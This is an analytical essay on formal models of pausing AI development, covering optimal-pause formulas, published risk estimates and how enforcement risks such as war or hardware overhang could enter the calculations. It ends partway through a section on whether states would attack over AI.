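# How models of slowing AI account for the risks that enforcement creates

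## What does a model of slowing AI weigh, and where does enforcement enter?

Proposals to slow AI development differ mainly in how long the slowdown would last and how strict it would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty with no end date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), disputes their position. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), describes milder plans. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues that slower progress could give safety researchers another year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk that each leading company may take, for example at 1 percent a month. Most such plans need enforcement, which creates its own dangers, such as a war over a suspected violation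 or a more reckless rush once work resumes.

Philosophers and economists have written small mathematical models of slowing AI that weigh the risk of launching superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, against the risks of waiting. A launch might end in catastrophe, and more years of safety research should make that less likely. But nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible during those years, and a superintelligence that worked as intended could have helped to prevent them.

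Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. A more skilful surgeon may be available next year, but the disease may kill the patient first. He prefers this comparison to the familiar one of Russian roulette because a patient who declines surgery is still in danger, unlike a person who declines to play roulette. He also grants that more capable systems may spread gradually, with no single moment of launch. The models assume a single launch to keep the algebra short, and Bostrom expects their structure to carry over to messier cases.

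### Hazard rates, state risk and transition risk

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at h per year for T years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−hT). Gan gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month. Over a year the cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. The gap widens for larger risks, so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

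When there are two independent dangers, the analyst can add their hazard rates and take one exponential to find the chance of surviving both. As *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes explicit, civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its cumulative hazard is finite. A hazard rate that never falls towards zero, such as a constant rate, therefore makes catastrophe certain eventually. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival drops to one half after about 690 years.

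In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, uses asteroids as its example. If nobody deflects them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. A step risk, which Toby Ord calls a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020), comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

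AI poses both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, a system already in use is a state risk, because each additional month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. A full pause removes the step risk for as long as the pause lasts, but the state risk from existing systems continues.

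This makes it less obvious that delay helps at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Slowing down then means spending longer at each dangerous level, so they conclude that slowing down for the sake of long-term survival is misguided. They also consider a world in which each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. In that world, speed doesn't change the total risk unless society stops altogether before the dangerous experiments. A temporary pause lowers risk only if the step becomes safer over time, and the case for waiting in the model below depends entirely on that assumption.

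### When waiting stops paying

The smallest model that contains both sides of the trade is one that Binder published in 2021. Bostrom lists it among the forerunners of his own work, and Gan uses a version of the same condition. It needs only a few quantities:

- The background hazard, λ, is the yearly chance of losing the future from causes other than the AI launch.
- The launch risk, P, is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Its value for a launch today is p0.
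- The safety-progress rate, r, is the proportional yearly rate at which launch risk falls while the launch waits.
- The pause length, T, is the number of years between the date when launch is possible and the launch.

The model assumes that a successful launch puts an end to the background hazard and that a failed one puts an end to everything. The planner wants to maximise the success probability, W, which is the chance of surviving the delay and then launching safely. Surviving T years has probability e^(−λT). By then the launch risk has fallen to P(T) = p0·e^(−rT), so a safe launch has probability 1 − P(T). Multiplying the two gives

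W(T) = e^(−λT) · (1 − p0·e^(−rT)).

To find the best pause, differentiate with respect to T. The product rule gives

dW/dT = e^(−λT) · [r·P(T) − λ·(1 − P(T))].

The factor in front is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. Its first term, r·P, is the launch risk that another year of research removes. The other, λ(1 − P), is the yearly chance that some other disaster destroys a future in which the launch would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as r·P is the larger, and it stops paying when they are equal:

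r·P = λ(1 − P), which rearranges to P = λ/(λ + r).

Because P only falls over time, the bracket changes sign once, from positive to negative, and the point of equality is a true maximum. Setting p0·e^(−rT) equal to λ/(λ + r) and solving for T gives the best pause length:

T* = (1/r) · ln[p0(λ + r)/λ].

If p0 is already at or below λ/(λ + r), the logarithm is zero or negative and the best pause has zero length.

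Bostrom summarises Binder's rule in a footnote as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. That rate is the proportional growth of the chance of a safe launch, r·P/(1 − P), rather than r itself, and it shrinks as the remaining risk P shrinks. The target level of risk, λ/(λ + r), does not depend on the initial risk p0. If two planners agree on λ and r, but one thinks AI very dangerous today and the other thinks it moderately dangerous, they should both launch at the same level of risk, though the first should expect to take longer to reach it.

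With any positive background hazard λ, the planner should launch eventually. A permanent pause has zero probability of success because a constant λ is fatal in the long run, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching. This conclusion depends on the assumption that λ stays constant for centuries.

### The base case

To illustrate the formulas, suppose the launch risk today is 20 percent, the safety-progress rate is 0.10 a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. At that rate of safety progress, launch risk halves about every seven years. The results are calculated from these illustrative inputs and are not estimates from any source.

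The target launch risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. The best pause is 10 · ln(0.2 × 101), or about 30 years. The probability of success is 96.1 percent with that pause, compared with 80 percent for launching now.

| Pause length (years) | Chance of surviving the wait | Launch risk at that date | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 12.1% | 87.4% |
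| 10 | 99.0% | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| 60 | 94.2% | 0.05% | 94.1% |

Delay helps most at the start, when research lowers launch risk by 2 percentage points a year and the background hazard adds only 0.08 points. By year 30, both rates are about 0.1 points a year. Ten years of waiting achieve nearly three quarters of the improvement that the best pause offers, and twenty years achieve about 95 percent of it. Ending the pause ten years before the optimum loses only 0.7 points of that improvement.

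The figure of 30 years follows from the chosen inputs and is no recommendation. Other defensible inputs give very different answers.

For p0, Gan collects some of the published estimates: 75 percent from the AI Futures Project for loss of control during a full-speed takeoff, 25 percent from Samotsvety Forecasting for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These describe different events over different periods, so none is strictly a p0. Used as rough stand-ins, with the other inputs unchanged, they give a best pause of between 16 years (at 5 percent) and 43 years (at 75 percent). A fifteenfold difference in the estimated risk changes the best pause by less than a factor of three.

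The background hazard is harder to estimate because it depends on which dangers an analyst includes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adds up Ord's estimates for the dangers other than AI. Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. McAleese's total for state risks is only 0.003 percent a year. With that figure as λ, the best pause in the base case lengthens to 65 years. Ord estimates a far larger risk from engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology, roughly 8 percent a century together. Spread evenly over the years, that is nearly 0.1 percent a year, close to the base case. The even spread is a simplification, since McAleese counts these as step risks that arrive with particular inventions.

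There are also reasons to set λ higher. The wait begins when superintelligence is already possible, and the systems that exist by then may themselves be dangerous. Bostrom thinks that near-AGI systems, those just short of general human-level ability, could spread the means to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between states enough to trigger a major war. In Gan's scenario of an 18-month takeoff, the hazard of pausing rises with capability. The benefit of a pause at the start clearly outweighs the risk of waiting, but at the usual level of safety research, an added month of waiting does more harm than good from about month 16. If λ were 1 percent a year, the best pause in the base case would shrink to about 8 years and the planner would accept a launch risk of 9 percent.

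The least certain input is r, the productivity of safety research, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured in units of hazard. In Gan's own calibration, fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. In Binder's model, that is an r of about 1.03 a year, ten times the base case, and it would make the best pause about 5 years. Slower progress, at 0.02 a year, would lengthen the best pause to 72 years. But if r fell below 0.004 a year, the planner should launch at once, because waiting would reduce the hazard too little to justify the exposure. Bostrom's own models also favour an early launch when progress is very fast or very slow, and the longest waits when it is in between.

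The shape of progress matters as well as its speed. If the risk from AI falls exponentially, each year of delay reduces it by less than the year before, and these diminishing returns eventually end the pause. McAleese instead guesses that the risk falls in a straight line, by 1 percentage point a year from 50 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, each year of waiting removes at least ten times as much risk as it adds, so the planner would wait the full fifty years until the risk from AI reached zero. Bostrom, by contrast, expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system and very slow progress later, which favours a short pause, taken late.

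W also leaves out everything except whether the future survives, so deaths from ordinary causes during the wait do not lower it. This suits an impersonal view, which counts all future people who might exist, better than a view that counts only people alive now.

### Enforcement as an increment

In the model so far, everyone waits during the pause, and the only downside is lost time. A real slowdown would involve inspections, sanctions and perhaps threats of force, and each of these could go wrong. Enforcement-induced hazard is the additional chance of catastrophe caused by imposing or policing a slowdown.

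The last clause of that definition matters because the path without a slowdown has its own risk of war. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether the pursuit of AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its military advantages or to deny them to a rival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the competitive race itself. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI would do could strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear.

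To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose that ten years of unrestrained racing carry a 3 percent chance of a catastrophic war, and ten years of enforced slowdown carry a 5 percent chance. Counting the whole 5 percent against the slowdown would ignore that racing carries most of the same risk. Because survival chances multiply, the added risk is 1 − 0.95/0.97, or about 2.1 percent. If the agreement instead calmed the rivals and the two figures were reversed, the added risk would be negative, and enforcement would count in favour of slowing down.

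A model can also overstate the risk from enforcement by including ordinary war risk, which is already part of λ. The term e^(−λT) already accounts for the extra exposure to it during a longer wait. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord guessed that perhaps one-tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if great-power war could be ruled out. Most of that tenth has nothing to do with policing AI. A planner who delays the launch by thirty years takes on thirty more years of it, even if every laboratory pauses voluntarily. Only the risk that ultimatums, inspections and accusations add should be attributed to enforcement. Separating the two is difficult in practice, since nobody will observe the same period both with and without enforcement.

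### Three places to enter it

Once an analyst has an increment in mind, there are three places in Binder's formula where it can go. With all of them present, and with exp(x) standing for the exponential function so that the letter e is free for another use, the success probability for any pause longer than zero becomes

W(T) = (1 − κ) · exp[−(λ + e)T] · (1 − M·p0·exp(−rT)).

Setting κ and e to zero and M to 1 returns the basic model.

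The enforcement shock, κ, is a one-time risk of catastrophe from starting enforcement, and it does not depend on the length of the pause. For example, one country might refuse to join a ban, and the others might bomb its data centres in the week the ban takes effect. If the crisis passes without a wider war, that danger is over. Enforcement by force is a plausible scenario. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that MAIM, a strategy by Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang, would have great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce controls on AI.

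The annual enforcement hazard, e, is an extra yearly chance of catastrophe for as long as enforcement lasts, so it appears alongside λ in the exponent. This risk comes from policing. Inspectors may misread a power station as a hidden computing site in any year, and each false alarm is another chance for a conflict. Bostrom's long list of ways a pause can backfire includes war over accusations of cheating and a strong control apparatus that tilts the future towards totalitarianism. A model could reasonably treat such a war as a shock, if most of the danger lies in forcing the first refusers to comply, or as an annual hazard, if most of it lies in keeping everyone compliant.

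Post-resumption risk is the additional launch risk that a pause creates. The multiplier M scales up whatever launch risk remains when work restarts. The usual example is an overhang, meaning hardware or algorithmic progress that accumulates during the pause and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Chips keep getting cheaper during a ban on training, so when the ban ends, developers can build in months what would otherwise have taken years of visible steps. McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let many more groups build a superintelligence, including small ones that cannot afford a safety team.

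## How have published models treated the risks of enforcement?

Bostrom's formulas contain nothing like κ, e or M. For most of his paper, he assumes that a planner can set the launch date, which he compares to turning a knob. He drops this assumption in a late section, "Theory of second best", where he points out that nobody fully controls the timing of AI and that attempts to improve it could make it worse. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or even just a campaign for one, might backfire, but he doesn't assign a probability to any of them.

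The table sorts the harms on his list by when they arise. The last column shows where each harm fits best in the extended formula. Those placements are interpretations, and some harms could go in more than one place.

| Harm on Bostrom's list | When it arises | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and those who warned lose credibility | Start | Slower safety progress (r) |
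| The campaign shows states how much AI matters and sharpens their rivalry | Start | Launch risk (M) |
| Some campaigners turn violent, and polarised politics blocks careful policy | Start | Slower safety progress (r) |
| AI firms close ranks and sideline safety researchers | Start | Slower safety progress (r) |
| Badly designed rules produce paperwork instead of safety | During | Slower safety progress (r) |
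| Work moves underground or to less scrupulous developers | During | Launch risk (M) |
| An exemption for national security moves work to the military | During | Launch risk (M) |
| Parties to a treaty cheat, or accusations of cheating start a conflict | During | Annual hazard (e) |
| A recession makes people see the world as zero-sum, and conflict increases | During | Annual hazard (e) |
| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers | During | Background hazard (λ) |
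| The apparatus that enforces the pause pushes society towards totalitarianism | During | Annual hazard (e) |
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse to pause again when it would help | After | Launch risk (M) |
| Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so the restart is explosive | After | Launch risk (M) |
| A brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban | After | Annual hazard (e) |

Four of the harms could follow from the campaign even if no government adopted a pause. None is a shock caused purely by enforcement, such as an attack on a country that refuses to join. In the basic model, a launch that never happens is a failure, so the permanent ban counts as an annual hazard. A 1 percent yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent therefore lowers the probability of success as much as a 1 percent yearly chance of a fatal war.

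Four harms on the list, three of which arise from the campaign itself, would slow safety research, and none of the three enforcement terms accounts for that. If a badly run pause halved the rate of safety progress in the base case, from 0.10 to 0.05 a year, the best pause would lengthen from 30 years to about 46, and its probability of success would fall from 96.1 to 93.6 percent. This kind of harm therefore makes pausing less worthwhile but makes the best pause longer. These figures, like the others below that use the base case, are illustrative.

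In a footnote, Bostrom describes two ways a pause might never end. First, people tend to discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, so the people in charge may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Second, even if they are consistent, the decision may always rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill, and each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

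### Who imposes the pause

The harms also depend on who pauses, and Bostrom distinguishes three cases. He worries least about a leading developer that uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new inspection agency, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop as well.

In the extended formula, κ and e would be close to zero for such a pause, but it could not last long because current leads are short. Bostrom puts them at a few months, and Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. In the base case, a six-month pause raises the success probability only from 80.0 to 80.9 percent. The gain would be larger if safety research sped up sharply once a finished system existed, as Bostrom expects it to.

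A government moratorium can last longer but is also more likely to outlast its usefulness. Bostrom sees more risk of bureaucracy, a shift to military projects, and self-coups, in which leaders already in office seize further power. He thinks officials who adopt a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to lift it than a government carried along by a mass movement that has stigmatised the whole idea of superintelligence. A rule that permits launch once a system meets a safety standard might be better in theory, but regulators would struggle to specify the standard precisely enough.

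An international prohibition could reduce some of these dangers. If it covered every new frontier system and had effective verification, no country could exempt its own military. But under a tightly enforced global ban, no competitor could end the pause by catching up. Bostrom therefore considers permanent relinquishment a greater risk under such a ban, and warns that the enforcement regime might eventually lead to global totalitarianism. Under looser enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative states and in the secret programmes of countries that had signed. Tighter enforcement thus lowers the launch risk by keeping development away from reckless actors, but raises the annual hazard.

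He also describes a more modest agreement. If the United States and China were about equally advanced in AI, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. A single value for enforcement could not describe all of these arrangements, because a company that stops voluntarily and a global inspectorate would need separate values.

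### What slowing down costs in the economic models

Economists have mostly measured the cost of slowing AI as lost income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Chad Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner should switch the AI off when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

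Additional consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so a year of life becomes relatively more valuable as the AI runs. Bostrom notes in his survey of earlier work that the best running time depends heavily on how fast this happens. He also mentions an extension by Houlden (2024) that adds growth from sources other than AI and lets a pause make AI safer. The downside of pausing in that extension is postponed growth. Neither version includes resistance to the decision to stop or a need to enforce it.

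Jones assumes a trade-off between growth and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner question this, because a society that slows down spends longer exposed to the dangerous technologies it already has. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and repeating the century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

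Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second reason for speed, that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In their model, existential risk can follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling as a society grows richer, as harms such as pollution can. This can happen even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last, because a planner spends more and more on protection. Faster growth then brings the safer period forward.

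In this model, the planner chooses what share of possible consumption to allow, and a lower share can represent a ban on dangerous production processes. Such a ban always reduces the hazard, and its only downside is lost consumption. The model leaves out the possibility that a ban could start a war or lead people to continue the banned work in secret.

For transition risk, the answer depends on how strongly danger responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Suppose that society halves its speed through some range of technologies, so that the passage takes twice as long:

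- If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard falls to a quarter and the total risk is halved.
- If ζ is 1, the yearly hazard is halved and the total risk stays the same. Jones's models implicitly make this assumption.
- If ζ is 0.5, the yearly hazard falls by only about 29 percent and the total risk rises by about 41 percent.

Without a policy response, slowing down reduces transition risk only if ζ is greater than 1, meaning that two risky experiments are more dangerous when they happen together than when one follows the other. Once society has started to give up consumption for safety, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), because faster progress then also prompts more protection. Here β measures how steeply the hazard rises as policy becomes laxer, and γ, which must exceed 1, measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If β and γ were both 2, a brief acceleration would lower the total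 risk for any ζ below 3.

A complete and permanent stop would be safest if all risk were transition risk, but not if there is any state risk. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary aimed at business executives, reads the revised paper as a case against technological pauses in general: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That reading goes well beyond the paper's result, which concerns speeding up or slowing down all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies, and they accept well-targeted measures that reduce risk without slowing general progress much.

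They also give an example in which acceleration is fatal. The hazard in year t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², so protection improves over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows faster than in proportion to 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is infinite and nobody survives. A pause on AI alone resembles this example more than it resembles a general slowdown, because safety research is supposed to continue while work on AI capabilities stops.

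McAleese offers a much simpler calculation, closer to how people weigh a pause informally. It compares the one percentage point of AI risk that a year's delay removes with the other risks that the delay adds. If natural disasters were the only other danger, the delay would add 0.0001 points, one ten-thousandth of the risk it removes. McAleese would speed AI up only if each year without superintelligence added more than about one percentage point to existential risk. McAleese discusses war and hardware overhang separately, as factors that could make AI itself more dangerous, and does not include enforcement in the yearly comparison.

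A term for enforcement risk would be easy to add, but the risk would have to be large to reverse the conclusion that delay is worthwhile. The threshold is even higher in the basic model than in McAleese's. With McAleese's starting risk of 50 percent, half of the futures that a war would destroy would have been lost to AI anyway. The dangers faced during a year of delay, including enforcement, would therefore have to total 2 percent before the first year was no longer worthwhile.

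### Compliance and rivals

Enforcement matters because a laboratory or a foreign government may refuse to slow down. In Gan's model, the regulator chooses among six rules, including a pause and a ceiling on monthly hazard. Gan writes each rule as a constraint on how a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, so a laboratory in the model cannot break the rule.

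Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule. For a rule that makes researchers use older models, inspectors need to know which model the researchers are using. For a hazard ceiling, outside assessors have to judge the hazard itself, which is much harder to observe than whether chips are idle. But the equations include no danger from a missed violation or a false accusation.

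In Gan's model, the foreign rival only limits how long development can be delayed. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows every milestone to slip by up to twelve months. Development that would take 18 months at full speed may therefore take up to 30. The model assumes that delay within that limit does not reduce security. The rival never speeds up in response, makes threats or attacks, and Gan states that the rival is outside the model.

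Gan also defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so a war over the rules would not count as one. In the main scenario, one policy leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Enforcement would need about a 73 percent chance of causing a catastrophe to cancel that benefit. That threshold is high because the starting risk is high. If a policy instead cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, an enforcement risk of about 9 percent would be enough.

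Game theory can also model the rival's choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of researchers, and assigns maximum safety to pausing. A state can win safely, lose safely or share in a catastrophe that ruins both. Its best choice depends on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning, the harm from losing control and how uncertain everyone is about what superintelligence requires.

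The model has four possible situations. If both states think losing control would be harmful enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If they consider the harm small relative to the prize, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it. In the fourth situation, also between the extremes, the leader may pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. A smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can win each make a stable pause more likely.

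In Roussel and colleagues' model, neither state can inspect, sanction or attack the other, and war is not a possible outcome. They mention the lack of verification mechanisms only in a footnote, as a practical obstacle to a moratorium. Omitting enforcement does little harm where both states want to pause, since such a pause needs little policing, but it matters much more when the leader pauses and the laggard races. A leader that fears catastrophe and sees its rival racing has a strong motive for sabotage or an ultimatum, but the model lets it only pause or race.

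Some earlier work argues that racing itself increases the threat of great-power conflict. Roussel and colleagues cite Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, who partly for this reason describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would do best if both held back, but neither dares to do so alone. If they are right, a slowdown might reduce the total risk of war, and the enforcement-induced hazard could be negative.

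### Two readings of the omission

There is a good case for leaving enforcement out of a timing model. The timing question has a clear answer that depends on a few quantities, while the harms on Bostrom's list depend on who imposes the pause, how, and at what stage. A single invented number for all of them would imply more precision than anyone's knowledge supports. Bostrom says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. His equations also omit the possible good side effects he mentions of campaigning for a pause, such as more money for safety research.

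A critic can reply that this method's equations support slowing down while its prose argues against it. In Bostrom's later models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists, but his abstract warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A reader who accepts both cannot tell whether the danger of a bad pause should shorten a two-year wait to one year or rule it out, because the equations include only deaths and postponed benefits as harms of waiting.

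Leaving out the risks of enforcement can bias a model towards slowing, but this criticism applies only partly to Bostrom, since many of his calculations already recommend an immediate launch. It applies better to Roussel and colleagues, because a moratorium that needs policing is less attractive than the costless one in their model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner already advise against broad slowdowns, and including a risk from enforcement would strengthen their conclusion. Bostrom comes closest to including such a risk when he doubles the yearly death rate during the pause, but he attributes the increase to the dangers of near-AGI systems, not to enforcement.

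## What changes if enforcement is a single shock at the start?

If all the danger of enforcing a slowdown comes in its first few weeks, in a crisis over a country that refuses to stop, the enforcement shock, κ, is the same size for a one-year pause as for a fifty-year one.

With no other enforcement risk, the success probability for any pause longer than zero is

W(T) = (1 − κ) · exp(−λT) · (1 − p0·exp(−rT)).

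Launching at once avoids the shock, so W(0) is still 1 − p0. The success probability therefore drops as soon as a pause begins, then rises as safety research proceeds. In the base case, a shock of 5 percent lowers the probability from 80 percent to 76 percent, and the pause has to last long enough to make up the difference. These figures and those below are illustrative arithmetic.

### Whether to pause, but not for how long

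Differentiating with respect to T gives the same expression as in the basic model, with a constant in front:

dW/dT = (1 − κ) · exp(−λT) · [r·P(T) − λ·(1 − P(T))].

Multiplying the bracket by a positive constant doesn't change where it crosses zero. If a pause is worthwhile at all, its best length is the one that brings launch risk down to λ/(λ + r). In the base case that takes 30 years, whether κ is 1 percent or 15 percent. The best length doesn't depend on κ because, at any point during the pause, the planner is choosing between launching now and waiting another year, and the shock has already happened.

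The shock does matter when the planner compares the best pause with no pause. Write W* for the success probability that the best pause would have without a shock. Pausing is then better only if (1 − κ)·W* is greater than 1 − p0, so the break-even shock is

κ = 1 − (1 − p0)/W*.

In the base case, the threshold for κ is 1 − 0.800/0.9608, or about 16.7 percent. The best pause stays at 30 years until κ reaches that threshold, then falls straight to zero, so no value of κ justifies a compromise of, say, 15 years. A planner who halves the pause out of worry about enforcement still takes the whole shock, but gets less of the safety research that was supposed to justify it.

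The break-even shock depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, rising from 2.5 percent when the launch risk today is 5 percent to about 74 percent when that risk is 75 percent. The best pause length changed by less than a factor of three over the same range. Two planners who disagree about the danger of AI might plan pauses of fairly similar length if enforcement were safe, but still disagree about whether to risk a confrontation to impose one.

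κ is also much smaller than the chance of a strike, or even of a war, because W counts only the loss of the future. Suppose that imposing a ban has an even chance of causing an armed clash, that one clash in ten grows into a nuclear war between great powers, and that civilisation never recovers from one such war in five. Then κ is 1 percent. Some authors set a lower bar for catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the term for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. If every nuclear war between great powers met that standard, the same invented figures would make κ 5 percent. An analyst who adopts the lower bar should adopt it for λ and p0 too, or the comparison will be unfair to enforcement.

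### The shortest pause worth imposing

A pause has to last long enough for safety research to repay the shock. Over a few years the background hazard makes little difference, so leave it out for a moment. The pause breaks even when

(1 − κ) · (1 − p0·exp(−rT)) = 1 − p0,

which rearranges to

T = (1/r) · ln[p0(1 − κ)/(p0 − κ)].

With κ at 5 percent, this is 10 · ln(0.19/0.15), or about 2.4 years. Solving numerically with the background hazard included gives about 2.5 years. Any shorter pause leaves the planner worse off than launching at once. If κ is as large as p0, the formula has no solution, because no amount of research can offset a shock as large as the risk that the research would remove.

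| Enforcement shock (κ) | Shortest worthwhile pause | Success probability with a 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 months | 95.1% |
| 5% | 2.5 years | 91.3% |
| 10% | 6.4 years | 86.5% |
| 15% | 15 years | 81.7% |
| 20% | None | 76.9% |

The minimum rises faster than the shock because each year of research removes less risk than the year before.

If enforcement is a single shock at the start, short pauses that need a lot of enforcement are harder to justify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China made a pact that nobody enforced elsewhere,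 they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

In the base case, a six-month pause can offset a shock of at most 1.2 percent, and a two-year pause at most 4.1 percent. The six-month American pause might easily stay under its limit, because it requires no confrontation with anyone abroad. The two-year pact is harder to judge. Extending it to the whole world would let it last for decades and so offset a much larger shock, but would also mean confronting every country that refused to join.

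These limits all depend on the speed of safety research. If it proceeds at about 1.03 a year, the rate implied by Gan's calibration, even a six-month pause could offset a shock of 9 percent.

### Repeated pauses and sunk risk

The shock occurs once per pause, so one long pause is safer than several short ones of the same total length. If each ban begins with a 5 percent shock, the world survives the shock from a single thirty-year ban with probability 0.95, but survives all three shocks from three separately imposed ten-year bans with probability 0.95³, or 0.857. Both plans allow thirty years of research before launch, but the single ban has a success probability of 91.3 percent, while the three bans together have one of 82.4 percent, barely better than launching today.

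The planner can stop before imposing all three bans, however. After ten years, launch risk has fallen to 7.4 percent, so an immediate launch would succeed 92.6 percent of the time. Waiting another twenty years would raise that to 97.0 percent if it brought no new shock. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the risk from a new shock is below about 4.5 percent, and a planner who faces another 5 percent should launch instead. Stopping after one ten-year ban gives an overall success probability of 87.1 percent, which is higher than if the ban is renewed twice.

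So κ can affect the total length of the delay after all, if the delay is split into separate periods. An expiry date guards against the permanent ban that Bostrom fears, but it may force the parties through the same crisis again. Extending a treaty that everyone is already complying with might carry almost no risk, whereas restarting one that has collapsed could be as dangerous as starting the first.

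Once the world has survived the shock, that risk no longer affects how long the pause should last. The planner faces the same launch risk and background hazard as in the basic model, with a 96.1 percent chance of success in the base case. Someone who opposed the ban because they put κ at 25 percent should still want the pause to run its full thirty years if the ban goes ahead and the crisis passes. Ending it early would not undo the danger already faced, and having taken a great risk does not justify extending the pause past year 30.

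The danger might instead come when the pause is lifted. As laboratories restart, one government might attack another's data centres to avoid falling behind. If the chance of this is fixed, W contains the same factor of 1 − κ, because the order of multiplication makes no difference, so the break-even value and the minimum length are unchanged. Although the risk isn't sunk during the pause, every plan that ends in a launch faces it, so it lowers the value of launching in year 10 and in year 30 by the same proportion.

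That equivalence fails if the size of the shock depends on when it happens. If rivals stockpile chips throughout the pause and the restart becomes more tense each year, each extra year of waiting makes the shock larger, so the best pause is shorter. If rivals' fears fade with time, the best pause is longer.

A shock at the end would also give officials another reason to keep postponing the restart, which a planner who maximises W would never do.

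### Would states attack over AI?

The case for a large κ rests on what governments might do if they feared a rival's lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI will necessarily provide a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get one's way in every field indefinitely. But a government might risk even nuclear war to stop a rival that it expected to gain such power and threaten its survival.

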